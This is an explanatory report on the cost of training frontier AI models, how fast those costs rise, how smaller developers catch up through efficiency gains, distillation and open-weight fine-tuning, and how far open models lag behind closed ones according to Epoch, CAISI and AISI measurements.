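Experiments are usually the largest expense left out of training cost estimates. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on other research, including testing ideas at smaller scale, generating training data and training unreleased models. The largest final run was probably GPT-4.5's. Epoch thinks it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, and the middle of those ranges gives a cost of around $390 million.

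The spending figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch also had to guess how many years one item, $1 billion of "research compute amortization", was spread over. Neither problem is big enough to reverse the finding.

Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that published accounts when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and is about 12% without it. If DeepSeek's share lay somewhere in this range, a $5.6 million run would imply $25 million to $58 million of research compute spending. This is only illustrative, because the shares cover all the models a company released in a year and DeepSeek isn't in the sample. It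 is still a better guide than the assumption Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had to rely on in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run.

The formula also fits reinforcement learning badly. In this stage a model attempts tasks, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Much of the work is generating the attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, which shows how little outsiders know about it. Leaving this stage out hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, which spent 0.2% of its chip-hours on the training that followed the main run and an extension to longer documents. It matters more for models trained to reason at length. Epoch allowed up to 30% of the base model's compute for OpenAI's first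 reasoning models.

Staff are the largest cost outside computing. Cottier and colleagues estimated that pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of four models released between 2020 and 2023, while energy made up only 2% to 6%. Across the whole company, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, a little more than the cloud bill reported earlier. This was 58% of its operating expenses, and the rest included salaries and marketing.

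### Grok 4 and the models of 2026

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, still has the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 150 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's. By its estimate, the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, 88 times the cost of DeepSeek's run. Epoch AI got the same cost from rental prices as from electricity plus the value the chips lost during training.

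However, both methods use the same estimate of chip-hours, which rests on public statements from xAI that Epoch calls vague. The estimates of FLOP and chip-hours together imply about 57% utilisation at 16-bit precision, well above Denain and Wu's range. Either xAI did much of the work at 8-bit precision or one of the two estimates is off. Even with an error of a factor of two, Grok 4's run would still be dozens of times as expensive as DeepSeek-V3's.

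No comparable estimate appears to exist for the closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, because their developers don't publish the parameters, tokens or chip-hours that the formula needs. Epoch AI had already labelled its figure for Claude Opus 4, from 2025, "speculative". For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch had to work backwards from Anthropic's remark that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which gave a ninefold range for compute. Outsiders also can't assume that each new model costs more than the last, since Epoch found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

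Company accounts give a rough idea of training costs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. If a tenth of that went on final training runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, the runs for all of Anthropic's models together would have cost about $600 million in those six months, but nobody outside the company knows whether that share still applies.

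### How fast the cost is rising

The older estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train, and projected that a run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Grok 4 cost more than their trend would have predicted for July 2025, which was about $300 million.

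Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster growth rate of 3.5-fold a year. Both rates can be right because growth sped up after 2020, when the newer compute trend starts. The newer rate is also consistent with trends in compute and chip prices. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, which together imply that costs grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49).

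These are averages over several years, though, and the highest publicly known training cost has hardly risen since Grok 4. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch's data to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, about the same as Grok 4's. Runs may have stopped growing for a while, or developers may no longer disclose enough for outsiders to see the growth. Anthropic's spending makes the second explanation more likely but doesn't prove it.

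Projections of training costs for 2026 differ widely. If costs multiply by 2.4 to 3.5 each year from Grok 4's level, they will reach $1.7 billion to $3 billion by the end of the year. *Sovereign by necessity?*, which relies partly on a consultancy's figures, projects hundreds of millions of dollars for 2026 and $1 billion to $3 billion only in late 2027. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) starts from about $1.5 billion in 2026 and projects $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce.

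That last scenario is a model, and its result depends on two assumptions. The first is that training compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, half Epoch's historical rate. The second is that memory prices slow the improvement in chip performance per dollar. Some evidence supports the second assumption. Memory rose from 52% to 63% of the component cost of AI chips in about two years, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, forecasts that the cost of a training run will keep growing two- to threefold a year. Even at the lower rate, Grok 4's $490 million training cost would grow to about $16 billion by mid-2030.

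Growth could slow before then. Training runs have been getting about 40% longer each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in compute. But a run that lasts too long produces an outdated model, because competitors who start later have better chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the sensible limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027. After that, developers would have to accept slower growth or use even more chips at once, which raises the upfront cost.

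### Buying or renting the cluster

Estimates like Epoch's $490 million include only part of the hardware's price, in proportion to how much of its useful life the training run uses up. That is the right measure for a company that will use the chips again. For a new entrant, the larger obstacle is getting the whole cluster. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the amount they attributed to the run. Epoch now estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. On current trends, the cluster for a leading model in 2030 would cost more than $100 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*.

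Renting spreads the payments over time, but data-centre owners want long commitments in return. Tom's Hardware totalled the deals in Anthropic's filing at roughly $800 billion, with terms running as late as 2036. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the machines. A newcomer would have to persuade data-centre owners that it could meet such commitments, which depends on the revenue they expect it to earn.

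According to the filing, either side can cancel Anthropic's rental of computing power from SpaceXAI with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. At full delivery the deal costs about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic spent per month on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceXAI, a competitor, will therefore soon be able to withdraw a large part of Anthropic's supply within about three months.

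### Data as an entry cost

Early developers collected most of their training text from the internet for free. Epoch AI estimates that the world has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens of public, human-written text, or 7 to 70 times what DeepSeek-V3 trained on. It also estimates that frontier training runs could use all of it before 2030.

Like GO-Science, Epoch thinks non-text and synthetic data can offset the shortage. Synthetic text shifts the cost from collecting data to the computing power needed to generate it. By one estimate, DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model started from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and solutions and generated trillions of tokens while practising on them. Relying on synthetic text favours companies that already run models on a large scale. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or about 37 trillion a year, two and a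 half times the size of DeepSeek-V3's training set. Only some of that output would be useful for training.

Material that teaches a model something valuable it can't yet do remains scarce. Developers pay specialists to write hard problems and judge answers. They also pay for training environments, which are simulated workplaces or software projects where a program can check whether the model did the task correctly. Some license archives from publishers. Developers seldom disclose the prices, so outsiders can't confidently include these costs in an estimate. A company with hundreds of millions of users has an advantage because it can see where its model fails and, if its terms allow, train on users' conversations. A newcomer has to pay testers for similar feedback or resort to distillation.

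Copyright is the only data cost with a large public price. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. International Business Times' *AI Giant Anthropic To Pay $1.5 Bn Over Pirated Books* reported that this was about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. The settlement, which a court approved in July 2026, was three times the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

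The $3,000 is not a going rate for training on a book, because the judge had ruled that the training itself was fair use, which needs no permission under American copyright law. He objected to Anthropic downloading millions of pirated copies to build a permanent library. Under that ruling, a newcomer that bought and scanned its books would owe the authors nothing more. But the ruling is the view of one district court, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* lists several open cases that Anthropic disputes, including claims from the largest music publishers and four actions in Canada. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and carry on, but a start-up facing a similar claim might have to close.

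### What public computing programmes can train

Several governments offer researchers and small companies free or cheap computing power. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. The European Union supports "AI factories" built around public supercomputers. The largest of these machines, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200s. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A GH200 contains a GPU with the same peak speed as an H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent.

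The table divides the chip-hours of each of the two training runs by the number of chips in each machine. The calculation assumes that a run uses the entire machine, and it counts a gigafactory's chips as H100s, although newer chips would be two or three times as fast.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | DeepSeek-V3's run | Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 21 days | 5 years |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 5 days | 14 months |
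| One planned EU gigafactory | 100,000 | 28 hours | 3.4 months |
| OpenAI's total, December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 2 hours | 6 days |

A public machine such as Isambard-AI can train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, and it can easily train smaller scientific models or adapt an open-weight one. But many projects share the machine, and a team with a tenth of it would need seven months for DeepSeek-V3's final training run, not counting experiments.

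A gigafactory could handle a training run the size of Grok 4's, but frontier runs will probably be larger by the time one opens. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs of mid-2028 will be about 125 times the size of Grok 4's. Britain has promised to expand its programme twentyfold by 2030, to roughly 110,000 H100-equivalents if Isambard-AI is the starting point, but it would face the same problem.

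The American programme has no single stock of chips to list in the table. The National Science Foundation has run the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot since January 2024, allocating time on existing government supercomputers and credits that companies donate. In 2023, the task force that designed the full version asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic spent nearly four times that amount on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

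## Estimating how soon smaller developers can catch up with less compute

A developer that can't afford to train a frontier model can wait for training to get cheaper. Training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 by 2021. The length of the wait depends on how fast training becomes more efficient, and published estimates for language models range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. The leading developers benefit from the same gains, so they can still be far ahead when a smaller developer reaches today's frontier.

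### Why capabilities spread while the leader stays ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. The first, fₕ, converts dollars into arithmetic operations at a rate that depends on chip prices. The second, fₐ, converts operations into performance at a rate that depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. An investment of i dollars therefore gives performance p = fₐ(fₕ(i)).

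As both conversions improve over time, reaching a fixed level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A fixed amount of money also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Both ideas come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to training data.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a diagram of three actors: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some capability X. One efficiency gain lets the large investor do so, a second lets the company, and a third lets the individual. The investor gets there first because it spends more, even if everyone uses the same methods. Each gain also raises the performance the investor can reach, so by the time the individual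 can train a model with X, the investor can train a much better one.

The diagram is conceptual and assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone gets new methods at the same time and that nobody can use a model they did not train. In practice, the first two assumptions fail in ways that mostly help the leaders, who have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their methods private. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Such methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs. The third assumption is also false, which helps everyone else, because an API or an open-weight model gives people a capability they could not afford to create. Someone who stole a leader's weights would also get the capability without waiting.

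A ceiling on performance would let smaller developers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a larger budget can no longer improve them much. Performance can also reach a practical ceiling, beyond which improvements don't help the user. An app that only has to recognise a fixed set of voice commands gains nothing from a model that understands rare words better, so a buyer with that task has little reason to care who leads the frontier.

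Even then, the leader may keep its customers by building its model into products they already use. In contests such as financial trading or litigation, a slight edge can decide who wins. Tucker and colleagues add that a company with more users earns more from the same improvement.

A smaller developer could also overtake the leader with a method the leader does not have. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need a method a hundred times as efficient to match the leader, and it would lose any advantage once the leader used the method too, with more compute. The leader is usually better placed to find such methods because it has more researchers and more compute for experiments.

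### A hundredfold gap in compute

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today, about a fifth of Grok 4's training run, and a smaller developer can use 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of DeepSeek-V3's. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the developer can reach the capability after t years, where gᵗ = 100, so t = ln 100 ÷ ln g.

Meanwhile, the leader's compute might keep growing fivefold a year, as it has in recent years. The third column below shows the ratio of the leader's compute to the smaller developer's that would then result. The last column shows the wait, ln 100 ÷ ln(5g), if the smaller developer's compute also grew fivefold a year.

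| Efficiency gain per year | Wait with fixed compute | Leader's compute advantage by then | Wait if both grow fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 85,000× | 1.7 years |
| 6× | 2.6 years | 6,300× | 1.4 years |
| 16× | 1.7 years | 1,450× | 1.1 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 610× | 0.8 years |

If the leader keeps growing, a smaller developer still reaches the leader's original capability at the same time, but that capability is further behind the frontier by then. A regulator worried about one dangerous capability should therefore look at how long the smaller developer will take to reach it, while a ministry that wants a national developer to match the leaders should look at the leaders' compute advantage.

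These ratios exaggerate the difference that users would notice, because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates this relationship on an earlier version of the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, GPT-5 is 0.56 points above GPT-4.5, and a hundredfold advantage in compute adds about 0.77 points. Increasing compute fivefold each year adds 0.27 points a year, while the frontier has been rising by 0.55. By these figures, a developer whose compute stayed constant would make about half of the frontier's annual progress, through better methods.

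Chips are getting cheaper, so a developer with a fixed dollar budget can buy about 49% more computing power each year at the recent rate. That would cut the longest wait in the table from 4.2 years to 3.1. Experiments lengthen the wait by using up compute. If they left only a tenth of the developer's 10²⁴ FLOP for the final run, every wait calculated for fixed compute would be 50% longer.

### Where the estimates come from

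The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), led by Anson Ho, who also led the *Rosetta Stone* paper. It covers only the pretraining of models from 2012 to 2023, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning used to train today's reasoning models. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts that this is false and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

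In December 2025, Ho and colleagues used a different approach and estimated that efficiency improves sixfold a year. They estimated how much extra compute alone improves capability by comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama, each with several sizes trained the same way. They attributed the rest of the frontier's progress to better methods. The first two families imply efficiency gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, but the third, Llama 3.1, implies twentyfold, which the researchers could not explain. Including statistical uncertainty, their range is 1 to 50 times a year.

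They also excluded models trained by distillation, meaning on the outputs of another model. That makes sense for measuring progress at the frontier, but a developer trying to catch up can distil, so the estimate may understate how fast others can follow.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) directly measures how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its researcher used scores from Artificial Analysis to find the least training compute with which any model had so far reached each level, then measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across levels was 16-fold per year, and an average with weights he chose himself was about 60-fold.

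Each level has only a few models, so results vary widely between levels. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates progress of about twofold a year at one level and 30,000-fold at another. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. The researcher removed both and got an average of 44-fold and a median that was still 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim.

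Shah's other objections are harder to answer. Newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests, and many reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to inference, where this method does not count it. Shah still agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catching up. The researcher's own forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the figure would fall between 2-fold and 200-fold.

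Shah also forecast that by late September 2026 some model would score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index with around 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 13 times as much. Artificial Analysis has changed its index since then, so current scores can't be used to check the forecast.

Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Tenfold is a reasonable figure for planning, though Ho stresses how uncertain it is. At that rate, the developer in the example waits two years. The wait is 14 months at 50-fold and 6.6 years at 2-fold, so a forecast of a particular year would be more precise than the evidence supports.

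### Whether large developers gain more from better methods

The example assumes that a new method helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. At the smallest scales, all the innovations they tested together made training only 7.9 times as efficient, while the 2024 estimate was a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

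Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. Around 2017, developers began replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which all the leading language models now use. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If that trend held up to the training budgets of 2023, switching to the transformer made training several hundred times as efficient. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data also helped large training runs most. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

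If they are right, a university group has seen much slower progress than a frontier laboratory. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny run by current standards, methods may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the chips did. Small developers would also struggle to discover the next such method, because it might look useless in any experiment small enough for them to run. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that some such methods made small models worse.

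There is little evidence for this at the scales that matter most. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying the results to the models of 2023 requires extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed only about a fifth of the total gain to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also ended their analysis at 2023 and did no experiments on data.

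The developer in the example, with 10²⁴ FLOP, already trains at a large enough scale to get the full benefit of transformers. Methods invented since 2023 may need even larger runs, but nobody outside the leading laboratories has the compute to find out.

Better data may help smaller developers more than better methods do. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Anyone can download these datasets, so a small developer gets the improvement almost free. But changing both together made training only 1.57 times as efficient each year. At that rate, the hundredfold gap would take ten years to close. These runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Patel and Han warn that careful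 data filtering may matter less for bigger models.

These slow rates are hard to reconcile with MIRI's faster ones, which also cover some very small models. One likely reason is that neither experiment had a small model learn from a much stronger one. Commercial developers routinely train small models this way.

### Distillation as a short cut

Distillation saves compute because the new model learns from the outputs of a stronger model, which has already been through the compute-intensive training needed to solve the problems. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of a language model called BERT with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, which a developer copying someone else's model does not have to supply.

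Laboratories distil their own models to make cheaper versions, which is uncontroversial, but distillation is disputed when it is used to copy a competitor's closed model against its terms of use. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025, after DeepSeek released R1.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gave the first detailed figures. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most requests concerned coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can supply the scores that reinforcement learning needs. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

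The American government made a broader accusation in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, also names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that China publicly rejected the claims. Tom's Hardware wrote in November that several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation explains their progress.

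Large-scale copying quite likely took place, since Anthropic can see its own traffic and says it traced some accounts to particular researchers. How much the copying helped is much less clear. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not give their exact size. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it supports export controls and argues that distillation makes them look less effective than they are.

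If each of the 16 million exchanges produced between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, the total was 16 billion to 160 billion. DeepSeek-V3 alone trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, roughly 100 to 900 times as many. Distillation on this scale could not have replaced pretraining, but it could have been very useful afterwards, when a developer teaches a capable model to reason or write software from a much smaller set of good examples. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look too few to explain much of its progress, although it may have obtained other outputs that Anthropic did not see. The accused companies are best placed to measure the effect properly, by comparing two copies of the same model, one trained with the disputed data and one without.

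### Defences against distillation

Anthropic's first defences, in February, mostly aimed to spot and block suspicious accounts. It trained software to recognise distillation in its traffic, checked some groups of customers more carefully and shared information with other laboratories and cloud companies. In October it said it had also restricted access to Claude's reasoning, the working a model produces before its answer. The reasoning is valuable to a copier because it shows how to reach the answer.

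Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that early evidence shows distillers collecting around 90% to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. These are probably the same result, since a tenfold fall is 90% and a hundredfold fall is 99%. The estimate is Anthropic's own and can include only the copying that Anthropic detects.

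Such defences cannot stop all copying. Tom's Hardware reported that foreign developers have also bought records of other people's conversations with American models. An article in Lawfare (2026), a publication on law and national security, argues that the American government lacks the leverage to do much about this trade. Developers can also distil open-weight models without fake accounts. The American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its model Inkling.

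If distillation was central to Chinese progress, the defences should slow the next Chinese models, particularly in reasoning and coding. But the American rule on rented chips could also cause a slowdown, and it took effect only five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so the two effects will be hard to separate. Distillation mainly helps a developer catch up, because its model can learn what the stronger model already does. To move ahead, the developer needs its own research and compute.

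### Training across many small sites

Developers without a large cluster can pool smaller ones over the internet. But chips training the same model must constantly exchange updates, and internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Newer methods reduce this traffic by having each site train alone for many steps and then send the others a compressed summary of its changes to the model.

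Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this approach for INTELLECT-1 in November 2024. The model had 10 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP. In March 2026 a project called Templar presented Covenant-72B as the largest run of this kind so far. It had 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1.

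That is still only about a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's training compute and a thousandth of Grok 4's. Participants in both projects supplied servers with data-centre chips, not home computers. Pooling lets people combine chips they already have, but ten sites with 100 chips each can at best do the work of one site with 1,000. To match even Grok 4's run, a project would need to attract tens of thousands of advanced chips for months, and their owners could usually rent them out instead.

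Spreading a training run over many small data centres could matter more to governments than to competition at the frontier, because a country that monitors only large data centres might miss it. The American rule on linked data centres partly addresses this.

### Reinforcement learning on an open model

A developer can avoid pretraining by downloading an open-weight model and improving it with reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect did this for INTELLECT-3 in November 2025, starting from a base model that Z.ai had released. The work took about two months on 512 Nvidia H200 chips, or about 740,000 chip-hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that is $1.1 million to $2.2 million, which a start-up or a public computing programme could easily afford. Prime Intellect reported that INTELLECT-3 did better in mathematics and coding than Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model.

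Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread over many sites than pretraining, because separate machines can attempt tasks without constantly exchanging data. Prime Intellect showed this in May 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a smaller model trained partly on attempts generated on machines around the world.

The compute required rises quickly for a developer that wants to compete with the best models, even in one field. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, released Composer 2, which it built by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code and with reinforcement learning. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model went into the base model. Downloading Kimi K2.5 for free therefore saved Cursor that quarter, along with the research needed to design such a model, but Cursor still had to supply about three times as much compute as Moonshot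 had.

This is the most practical route for a smaller developer with a narrow purpose, because the developer can improve a model at the tasks it cares about without paying for the pretraining that gave the model its general knowledge. But INTELLECT-2, INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2 all started from Chinese open-weight models. If those releases stopped, developers would have to find another base or pay for pretraining themselves as the frontier advanced.

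## Measuring how far open models are behind

Anyone who builds on an open-weight model starts as far behind the frontier as that model is. Estimates of this gap published in 2026 range from two to nine months, mostly because they rely on tests that measure different things.

### Turning scores into months

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates how far an open-weight model is behind as gap = D − T, where D is the model's release date and T is the release date of the first closed model to score at least as high. The open-model lag is the average of these gaps over many open models.

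Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in Epoch AI's table of May 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

Epoch also counts the gap in points on a given day, and this figure can behave quite differently. On 20 April, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was 6.1 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap jumped to 7.8 points, although in time the open model had fallen only three days further behind. (Epoch's scores shift a little whenever it refits the index, which is why its June table put GPT-5.5 Pro two points higher.)

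The frontier's rate of progress can be used to convert between a lag in months and a gap in points. At 14 to 15 points a year, a four-month lag equals about five points, and an eight-point gap corresponds to a lag of six and a half to seven months. Because the frontier advances in jumps, this conversion is better for checking a published lag than for replacing one.

### Epoch's averages

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been three months, or about 7 points, behind on average since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

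For the 2026 figure, Epoch measures the lag on each day of the period and averages the results. It takes the best open model available that day, finds the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better than that model, and counts the days since. The average therefore includes the wait for the next open release. If an open model is four months behind when it is released and has no successor for two months, the lag grows to six months, while measuring only on release day would put the lag at four months.

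Four months is nevertheless short for a gap of eight points, mainly because Epoch uses a generous test of catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times and refits the index each time. An open model counts as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits, so it can count as level even if it is probably worse. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The six-month figure is the better guide for a buyer who wants to know when an open model is likely to be as good as a particular closed one.

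The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are losing ground. The earlier average covers almost three years, and the later one covers five months in which only a few open models held the lead. The averages also combine lags of very different lengths. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, an independent benchmark. DeepSeek's R1 came only four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it did not fully match it.

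### The government tests

In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI fitted a statistical model similar to the one behind the ECI to 16 benchmarks and 35 models. Two of the nine benchmarks it reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro were held out, meaning their questions are not public. CAISI also committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well.

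The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while Artificial Analysis's index shows it roughly steady. Both are reasons to look for other evidence, but CAISI's next result was more favourable to a Chinese developer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

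The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 again performed like the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like a closed model released five months earlier.

AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI's summary puts both open models four to seven months behind, but DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind on this exercise. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not itself at the cyber frontier.

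In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI warns against extending its results to other abilities or using them to predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

The two institutes then jointly tested a stronger open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) doesn't estimate the lag in months, but it shows how much of the April jump Moonshot had matched by July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. In a separate test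 of 41 browser vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choice on the target, while the best American models did so on about 20.

### The estimates of autumn 2026

Later estimates need more care because several were reported second-hand. Tom's Hardware reported that in September Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put open models three to six months behind, but did not explain how Mozilla reached that estimate. Mozilla had described the gap as "just 3%" when it announced its first *State of Open Source AI* report.

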